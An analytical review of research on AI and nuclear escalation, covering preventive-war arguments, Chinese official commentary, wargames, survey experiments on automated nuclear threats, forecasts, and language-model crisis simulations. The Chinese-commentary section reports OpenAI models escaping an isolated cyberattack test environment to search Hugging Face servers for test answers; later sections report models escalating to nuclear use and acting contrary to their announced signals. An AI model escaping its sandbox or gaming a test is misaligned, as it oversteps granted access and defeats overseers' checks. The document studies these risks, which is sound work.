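A lead in AI would provide a motive for attack only if it were both very large and lasting. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives a hypothetical example in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and the last of the American navy's planned Columbia-class submarines would face sensors that would otherwise have arrived long after the period its designers had planned for. The example assumes that faster research turns directly into equipment at sea.

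James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, contributes the strongest reply in the RAND collection. He doubts that AGI would allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could rehearse such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could keep its computers disconnected from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. If he is right, even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. His view has some historical support, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and could not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

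How long a lead would last is disputed. Wildeford and Delaney note that China and the United States are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could turn those months into an unbeatable lead. In July 2026 RAND published scenarios in which a country or company that loses the race to advanced AI later overtakes the winner because it copes better with accidents and disruption. A losing government that expected a chance to overtake the winner would have much less reason to attack.

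Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think people and organisations will limit the speed of its effects. Even if AI finds new drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials still take years. The paper does not discuss preventive war, but if it is right, a rival's breakthrough would take years to become military power, and other states could use that time to copy it, find a defence or negotiate. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor set out the original argument, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It argues that where mistakes can kill, use lags decades behind invention.

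Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told OpenAI's researchers much the same about armed forces. He compared them with a guest at a feast, saying that if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat".

This argument is persuasive about fleets and armies, which take decades to replace, but less so about cyberweapons, which a small team can use as soon as they work. It also depends on AI not automating its own research. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that it could, and have begun to test this by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues write that AI has improved rapidly where success is easy to check, and much less on open-ended work. Results like these go out of date quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with each generation of models.

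The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion into three camps, which see AI as a mirage, as a normal technology or as a path to autonomous power. Mainly the third camp finds a decisive lead plausible, but a government in that camp could attack over a project that the other two would consider harmless.

### Chinese official writing on loss of control

The published debate about MAIM is largely American, so it provides little evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe. The best recent evidence is an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, signed Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint. They might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival, Qing Yuan writes, during an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI's abilities. The essay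 also warns that errors by military algorithms could make a conflict escalate quickly.

An earlier commentary on the journal's website, signed Zhong Yan (2026), followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for material about the test. Zhong Yan compares this to a pupil leaving an exam to look for the answers in the teacher's office. The commentary treats loss of control as a real risk, though it acknowledges that some experts think such fears are exaggerated, and it blames America's light regulation.

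These texts support one premise of the argument for prevention. Writers close to the Chinese leadership accept that an AI project in one country could endanger everyone, and if Beijing believed that an American laboratory was about to lose control of a system, it might have a motive to stop it even without fearing American domination. But neither text threatens sabotage or calls an AI lead decisive. Qing Yuan recommends that governments build trust through cooperation on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and complains of export controls that split the AI supply chain. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar official statements, including a warning that AI could become "a runaway wild horse". (Qing Yuan ends with a more hopeful horse, a swift one that humanity should learn to ride.)

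Party journals are also meant for foreign readers, and a warning about American laboratories suits a government that wants more influence over global rules. Soviet fears in 1983 sounded like propaganda too, and American analysts were wrong to dismiss them for that reason.

### The premises that carry the argument

The argument depends more on what leaders expect a rival's AI to do than on what it can actually do. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that a mistaken fear, like the Soviet one about the Pershing II, could be enough to motivate an attack. There is some evidence that influential people believe a lead in AI could bring a lasting advantage. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". But when Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, none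 was confident that they could predict the future of AI or that they knew the best course. Leaders that uncertain are unlikely to start a war over a forecast, though they might approve sabotage as a precaution.

The premise that an attack would succeed is only partly supported, because data centres are clearly vulnerable but there is no good evidence that destroying them would stop a programme for long. The premise that retaliation would stay limited has the least support, because nobody has tried such an attack on a nuclear power. Secret sabotage is therefore the most plausible result of a race. The most plausible route to war is that the victim discovers the sabotage and takes it for the start of a larger attack.

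Specialists disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks speed makes companies and governments careless. He also thinks a state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and governments are least likely to be open when they think they are close to winning.

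Others would rather weaken the belief that the first to succeed wins everything. A government that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against whatever a rival's AI produces. The idea comes from measures that steadied the cold war's nuclear rivalry.

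## Wargames, survey experiments and forecasts with human participants

Hardly anyone has lived through the kind of crisis in which a leader must decide whether to sabotage a rival's data centre or believe a machine's alarm. No two states have fought a nuclear war, so researchers invent crises and study how people respond. In a wargame, players act as officials and respond to a script or to one another. In a survey experiment, people read one of several versions of a story, assigned at random, and researchers compare the answers between versions. Other researchers ask specialists and practised forecasters how likely a nuclear war is.

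The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and a ruined world. The result shocked the players and helped to turn American policy away from the idea that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. The Pentagon's planned emphasis on limited strikes brings that idea back. But different players in Proud Prophet might have stopped sooner, and nobody can tell from one game how much of the result was luck. According to an article in War on the Rocks, even games billed as systematic analysis usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, which would not be acceptable in other sciences.

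### RAND's game with autonomous forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues (RAND, 2020), includes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. Participants played China, the United States and American allies such as Japan, each of which had large numbers of autonomous systems. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, retells the game move by move.

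China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fire without human approval. China only watched, then followed its AI's instructions to send one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move seemed pointless to the bewildered Americans, and the blockade failed.

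China next turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. Nobody had died so far, and the Chinese side may have thought these attacks carried little risk. Its opponents found the attacks unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China answered with a full missile attack on the fleets around the islands, and the fleets withdrew. The American players said afterwards that they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

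RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can stop to think and the loss of a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The Chinese side was closer to the dangerous arrangement, while the Americans and Japanese were closer to the safer one. But the safer arrangement left China to choose when the conflict would intensify.

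A real incident gives some support to the point about crews. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The game suggests that an attacker can rely too much on this restraint. China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft in the game led to inadvertent escalation, because the other side took them more seriously than China seems to have expected.

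RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, though, the clearest failures were misunderstandings. The Americans had plenty of time to think about the one-ship blockade and still could not make sense of it, so slower machines would not have solved that problem. The study, which RAND called exploratory, concerned conventional war. It is good evidence that such misunderstandings can happen, but it cannot show how often they would.

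### The Hoover Institution's games

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same crisis game many times to measure how often different outcomes occurred. The 580 players included military officers, officials and academics from many countries. Each group of players acted as the government of a state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether the group had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the rival's nuclear command and control, and whether its own command and control was vulnerable to a similar attack. The *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative*, which Jacquelyn Schneider directs at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, provides the materials for others to host the game.

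Schneider and colleagues found no immediate pressure on groups unsure of their own command network to fire early, before they lost the ability to fire at all, although many people fear that governments would do so. The greater danger came from groups that trusted their cyber weapon, which were readier to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Many groups that had such a weapon used it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, add that in one of the game's scenarios between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with a cyber weapon launched a nuclear attack. Groups that knew of a weakness in their own network responded less directly, by giving launch authority to lower commanders or to automatic systems.

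This result is fairly consistent with the early 1980s, when Soviet leaders built Perimeter and did not strike first. It also suggests that an American government confident in its cyber weapons or its tracking of Chinese missiles might be more dangerous in a crisis than a frightened Chinese government. But the 580 players decided in groups, so the percentages for any single scenario rest on a small number of decisions. Fear is also harder to create in a wargame than confidence, because a player who reads that his network may fail does not feel what Andropov's generals felt.

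The game was about cyber weapons, so its lesson for AI is indirect. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* adds that passing all information through a few central points makes a network more efficient but also gives an enemy a reason to attack those points, which can encourage deliberate escalation. An AI system that combined data from every satellite and radar would be such a point.

Another Hoover game puts AI at the centre of the crisis. Joshua Keating, a journalist at the American news site Vox, describes playing it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). He played in Washington in the autumn of 2025 with congressional-style staffers and China specialists from both American parties. The players acted as the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission and advised Xi Jinping during a crisis that began when the United States announced new missiles for Taiwan. Both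 sides held exercises, and a Chinese maritime militia fired on an American helicopter without killing anyone.

A Chinese naval commander then asked permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of all the ships in the area, tell friend from foe and fire faster than a person could order it to. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group agreed to switch it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later the system malfunctioned, opened fire on an American ship and killed some of its crew. American politicians demanded revenge, and Trump was soon close to a formal alliance with Taiwan.

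Every group kept a person in control of firing, despite assurances that the system was reliable, and no group changed its mind as the crisis grew worse. This counts against the fear that officials will hand over decisions as soon as they are short of time. The players' caution might not be enough, though, because they had no way to check that the system would follow the setting they chose. In the game, it fired without the order it was supposed to wait for. That malfunction was scripted, so it illustrates the risk but provides no evidence that such a system would fail. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official who now works on AI governance, told Keating that human control means, at a minimum, that a system will not exceed the authority someone has given it.

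The players were also Americans imagining how Chinese leaders think. Schneider has run games on AI and crises for several years, with players on both sides of fictional conflicts, but a Washington staffer playing a Chinese general still brings American assumptions to the role. A real member of the commission would have to worry about how Xi would react, as well as Washington.

### Why an automated threat can be more believable

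Everyone in the Hoover game treated automation as a risk to accept for the sake of speed. A government might also want automation to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Sceptics therefore think nuclear weapons do little except deter attacks on one's own territory. They point to 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and India refused to accept the result despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

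Thomas Schelling, an American economist and strategist, compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver knows he must swerve or crash. Leaders have tried to do something similar by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break or by keeping forces on high alert, but a person still has to decide to fire. A computer takes retaliation into account only if someone programs it to, so handing it the decision is the closest equivalent to throwing away the wheel.

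The target does not have to be sure that the machine is on. Let *a* be the target's estimate of the chance that the automatic system is really working, *r* the chance that it would then fire if the target crossed the line, and *h* the chance that the leader would fire if the decision were still his. Then

chance of a nuclear attack = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the leader would carry out the threat himself, and that it will back down if the chance of attack is above 10 per cent. It ignores an ordinary threat. If it thinks the system has a 30 per cent chance of being on, and would fire nine times out of ten if it is on, the chance of attack rises to about 31 per cent and the target backs down. It would back down at any chance above about 6 per cent that the system was on.

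This is why a leader would be tempted to claim that he had switched the system on while leaving it off, or to keep a secret way of stopping it. But his opponents know this, and the more they suspect a bluff, the lower their estimate of *a*. The surest way to convince them is to actually give up control and let them find out. If they resist anyway, he then faces a nine in ten chance of a nuclear attack that he may not want, whereas he could still have backed down if he had been bluffing.

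Horowitz applied this reasoning to the Cuban missile crisis in a 2019 paper that Keating also describes. If John F. Kennedy had set automatic weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to run the American blockade, Moscow might have found the blockade more convincing. But Kennedy would have had to trust the machines to interpret every ambiguous event as he would have, in a crisis when a Soviet submarine captain, out of contact with Moscow, nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. Horowitz doubted that armed forces would give up so much control.

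### The experiment on British politicians and public

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin will make the final decision. In the other, he has announced that a computer will fire automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the second they also confirm that the system is on.

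The researchers ran the experiment three times. The first two samples came from the general public, and each person read one of the two versions. The third sample was members of parliament, who each read both versions, in random order, because there were so few of them. After the first study, the researchers dropped the sentences stating outright that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override and the blunt wording could have exaggerated the effect.

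| Participants | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% without automation | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher |
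| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both cases) | Support about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The results are suggestive but inconsistent. Automation made the threat more believable to the public in both studies, but clearly reduced the public's willingness to resist only in the first. The politicians thought the automated and non-automated threats equally likely to end in nuclear use, but were less willing to defy the automated one.

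Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and they may have preferred to avoid the worst outcome even if it was no more likely. They may also have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The pattern is less surprising in light of a figure in *Out of the Loop*, the 2025 version of the paper. Even among the public, in the first study, belief in the threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to resist.

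The effect on politicians is also small in absolute terms, since nine percentage points of 117 people is about ten. The politicians saw both versions, and a comparison can change people's answers, as it did when Slovic and Lin's participants saw two nuclear strikes side by side. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little distortion from this kind of design, but the design is still a reason for some caution about the parliamentary result.

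Making the nuclear threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. The studies also tested a vaguer warning, in which Putin told NATO not to attack but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35 per cent of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The politicians' estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose only from about 34 to 39 per cent. A government that wanted to frighten its opponents could therefore get much of the benefit by making an explicit threat, without building an automatic system.

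Explicit threats also worked against Russia by increasing British public support for military spending and for keeping nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly add to this effect. The politicians' lack of concern about accidents is perhaps more troubling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have trusted governments to test such a system properly, and that leaders may be less reluctant to adopt one than many people assume. Fear of an accident might also help the side making the threat by encouraging its target to give way. But NATO would have this reason to give way only if doing so led Russia to switch the system off, since otherwise the system could still fire by mistake.

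The researchers told every participant that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, so the experiment left out the hardest part of making one, which is convincing the other side that it is real. In a real crisis, the agencies would have to find out whether the software was running in a Russian bunker and whether anyone could stop it. Russia could stage a demonstration or send private messages, but NATO might still suspect a bluff. The true effect is probably smaller than the measured one, although the arithmetic above suggests that even a modest suspicion that the threat is real might be enough.

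Russia is the obvious country to worry about. Unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has not made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, and it has Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the Soviet Union built Perimeter for defence, but a similar system could protect a conquest by threatening nuclear attack on anyone who came to the victim's aid. They do not recommend that any state build one.

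### A nine-country test of automation bias

An automated threat frightens people because they expect the machine to act. Automation bias is a quieter problem, and Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in a study published in 2024. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether they belonged to his or her own side or to the enemy. Some then received advice, either from a human analyst or from an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers counted how often people switched. (The task resembles the one that Soviet air defence got wrong over the Korean airliner.)

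People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those with a little more were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the researchers described the adviser. These findings are the evidence for the period of overconfidence in Horowitz's framework.

The finding suggests that a short course might turn a cautious officer into a credulous one, and that only longer experience would correct this. But the researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge, rather than giving them different amounts of it, and those who seek out AI may be more trusting or more careful for other reasons. The participants were also ordinary adults identifying pictures with nothing at stake. A professional watch officer has procedures, colleagues and a second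 source of data. He could also lose his career by overruling a system that turns out to be right, and a picture test cannot measure that pressure.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

Such experiments can show that automation makes a certain mistake more common, but they cannot measure how likely a nuclear war is, so researchers have asked people to estimate the odds. The largest such study was done in 2024 by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction. It asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045, meaning the death of more than 10 million people from nuclear weapons. The typical specialist gave a chance of 5 per cent and the typical superforecaster 1 per cent.

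If the risk were spread evenly over about 21 years, the specialists' 5 per cent would be roughly one chance in 400 each year, or about seven in a million each day. The superforecasters' 1 per cent would be about one in 2,000 each year, or little more than one in a million each day. That daily figure is close to the one for calm periods in the earlier false-alarm example, in which nearly every warning was false. Even at the specialists' daily figure, almost any single alarm would be a mistake. But neither group thinks the risk is spread evenly. Most of it presumably falls in a few bad weeks, when the daily risk could be thousands of times higher.

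The same institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, found a similar gap. Specialists gave an 8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4 per cent. The two groups discussed their reasons for months, but their estimates hardly moved closer.

Superforecasters tend to begin with how often something has happened before, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Specialists know of many near misses, and may have chosen their profession because the danger already worried them. The historical record cannot settle which group is right. If someone in 1945 had considered every possible yearly risk equally likely, and had then seen 79 years without a catastrophe, the standard calculation would still give about a 21 per cent chance of one in the next 21 years. Both groups' forecasts are far below this, so both must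 be relying on other reasons for confidence, such as the strength of deterrence.

The passage of time will do little to show who was right. If 2045 arrives without a catastrophe, that will be very weak evidence in the superforecasters' favour, because they gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the specialists gave it 95 per cent. A forecaster's good record on elections and oil prices is a reason to respect their judgement about nuclear war, but that record comes from questions that are settled much sooner.

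The 2024 study's main question covered nuclear catastrophe from any cause and did not single out AI. The 2022 tournament treated AI as a separate source of catastrophe. Neither set of headline figures therefore shows how much the forecasters thought AI would add to the danger of nuclear war. Both also came before New START expired and before the advances in AI of the past two years. A survey of 85 experts by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, published in 2021 and cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, comes closest to a direct answer. A large majority of the experts thought that emerging technologies such as AI made inadvertent nuclear escalation more likely, but they did not estimate by how much.

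More recent figures are not directly comparable, though they can look much more alarming. In a survey that the Atlantic Council published in 2025, almost half of some 350 strategists expected at least one nuclear weapon to be used within ten years. That is a share of respondents, not a probability, and a single explosion is a much lower threshold than 10 million deaths. The 50 per cent chance of nuclear use that the CIA reportedly estimated in 2022 applied only if the Russian front in southern Ukraine collapsed.

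A conditional estimate like the CIA's may be the most useful kind. The chance of nuclear war in a given year is the chance of a serious crisis multiplied by the chance that the crisis becomes nuclear, and people who disagree about the product may agree about one of its parts. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, by Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, sets out the material for a 2024 Carnegie Endowment pilot study that used conditional estimates. Participants received detailed scenarios for crises in 2029 between the United States and China, North Korea or Russia, with assumptions about each country's weapons and policies. The same method could isolate the effect of AI if half the forecasters received a crisis in which the warning system used AI and the other half received the same crisis without it.

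### From invented crises to real ones

A randomised study measures the difference between two groups' answers more reliably than the level of either group's answers. If the groups read the same story except for one sentence, that sentence probably caused any large difference. The claim that automation makes a threat more frightening to the British public therefore has fairly good support. There is much less support for the finding that British politicians think a Russian nuclear attack would be 39 per cent likely, because that number depends on every other detail of the story. One of those details, that the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025, has already turned out to be wrong.

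Results also depend on the form of the study. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compared a survey with an online wargame called SIGNAL, both about nuclear weapons tailored for limited use. The presence of such weapons made people more likely to escalate in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the game, where players faced the consequences of their choices and opponents who could respond. If this holds more widely, surveys may exaggerate how readily people would use nuclear weapons or give in to a threat.

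It is less clear whether ordinary people can stand in for leaders. *Out of the Loop* cites a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 experiments on both the public and elites. The two groups reacted in the same direction in more than 98 per cent of cases. But other studies have found unusually large gaps between them on nuclear questions, and the British politicians differed from the British public. Most members of parliament would have no part in a British nuclear decision anyway, because the prime minister makes it.

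Games can reveal things that survey designers would not think to ask about. Another article in War on the Rocks points out that players bring their professional habits and unspoken beliefs to the game, and that how and why they reach a decision can be more useful to know than the decision itself. RAND could not have learned from a survey that American players would be unable to understand a one-ship blockade.

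No researcher can reproduce exhaustion, personal fear or real responsibility for millions of lives, and it is hard to say whether these would make escalation more or less likely. Kennedy's advisers had days to change their minds in 1962, whereas most games end within a day. Players also know that they are in a study about AI. The groups in the Hoover game were formally asked to decide how far to trust a system they had just heard of, and they were careful. An officer in a real crisis may have used the same software every day for years and may not notice that there is a decision to make about whether to trust it.

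## Simulated crises played by language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same crisis hundreds of times at little cost. Some researchers use them to learn how a model might behave if a government asked it for advice. Others want to replace human players with them, which works only if the models choose roughly as people would.

In the best-known early study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, tested five models in crises among eight invented countries, with a single model playing all eight in each game. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, with escalation scores ranging from −2 for moves such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated,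 sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Even so, peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones and nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The most aggressive model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for giving the kinds of answers people prefer.

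In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are long obsolete, but later work has kept finding that models' answers depend on how researchers set up the question.

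### A tournament between three models

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published a more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

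One state, Alpha, has 1,944 nuclear warheads, 16 army divisions and a young president who worries about looking weak. The other, Beta, has 347 warheads, 140 divisions and an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. Payne modelled them loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. They are a poor match for 1983, when the Soviet Union had the larger arsenal.

Each turn works as follows:

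1. Both models assess the situation, including how far they can trust the opponent's announcements.
2. Both predict the opponent's next move.
3. Each chooses a signal, which announces what it means to do, and an action, which need not match the signal. They choose simultaneously, and neither sees the other's choices until the turn is over.
4. The program compares the two actions and shifts territory towards the side that chose the more escalatory one. The wider the gap, the more territory moves.
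5. An action at the nuclear level carries a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which raises it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knows that it was one.

The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each has a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models see only written descriptions. A side that gets five points ahead in territory wins at once. Otherwise the game stops after 40 turns, or at an earlier deadline in 12 of the games, and the side with more territory wins.

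### Nuclear use, deadlines and unused concessions

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels. Each model has 14 results, because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
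| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games. Payne calls the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

The first column somewhat overstates how often the models fired, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a tactical strike on the scale, so a model that made the threat without firing anything also counts. The totals also include 46 accidents in 18 games. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study for presenting these as the models' own behaviour. The criticism is fair for the totals, which do not show how many accidents carried a model over the tactical threshold, but less fair for full nuclear war, because Payne explains those cases.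 GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games only because the accident rule moved its choices to the top of the scale. It had chosen a final warning, one step below, in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below, in the other. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned of an imminent enemy attack.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models and reached the tactical level in one case out of six. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Claude won more often without a deadline, taking all six of those games but only two of six with one. Payne suspects that human feedback had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence but no absolute prohibition. It could put off escalating while turns remained, but on the last turn restraint meant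 certain defeat. He cannot test this explanation without access to OpenAI's training methods.

The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. According to one set of instructions, the side that struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". Another described a plot to overthrow the government, in response to which "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. But one deadline scenario was only a contest for mining rights, in which the side holding more land on turn 15 took everything. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games in that scenario, so the deadline or the winner-take-all rule probably had some effect of its own. A leader with ten minutes to answer a missile warning faces a much harsher deadline than any in the tournament.

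No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which was chosen 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this puzzling and rather alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. The rules may be a simpler explanation. Concessions were at the bottom of the scale, so a player who made one would lose territory after almost any move by the opponent, and the scoring did not let players reach a settlement by conceding. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev each gave up missiles they had placed near the other's country and both could call the result a success, but the tournament had no such outcome.

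Threats did not work well either. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent backed down on the next turn in only 27 per cent of cases. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced about 84 per cent of the time. Around the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions exceeded its announcements 70 per cent of the time, and its opponents did not learn to expect this.

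### A game that ended in nuclear war

In one game about a threatened government, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini as the turn-20 deadline approached. On turn 17 it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat against Gemini's forces but launched only a conventional offensive. Gemini interpreted this as another mismatch between GPT-5.2's statements and its actions. It predicted an all-out conventional effort on turn 19 and dismissed the possibility of full nuclear war as a bluff.

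GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and its reasons included stopping the enemy before turn 20. Its signal that turn was accurate, but Gemini could not see it in time. Then came an accident, which had a chance of at most 15 per cent. It raised the action by the full three steps, from strikes on troops in the disputed area to an attack on the capital and other cities, and the game ended there. (Several footnotes in Payne's paper still record the attack as GPT-5.2's own choice, which his main text contradicts.)

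The escalation was accidental, since neither player had chosen to attack cities, but it began with a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons. Gemini made a mistake familiar from human crises by treating good evidence that its opponent exaggerated as evidence that the opponent would never act.

The ending also shows that the rules leave out second-strike capability, which is their largest gap. A full attack wins territory and can end the game before the other side can retaliate. Mutual destruction happens only if both sides choose a full attack on the same turn. In reality, Gemini's state would have had submarines and perhaps missiles left to fire. A senior RAND researcher asked whether the simulation's design encouraged escalation, and on this evidence it did.

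Payne replies to a related criticism, that the cold-war setting primed the models to imitate history, by pointing out that three models given the same states and stories behaved in three different ways, and that each behaved consistently whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show that any of them would have used nuclear weapons so often under rules that punished it. Payne also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the scenarios are deliberately artificial. An article in War on the Rocks calls the study more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it.

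### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger and simpler test came six months later from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data company Scale AI. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. Eight American and Chinese models answered each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

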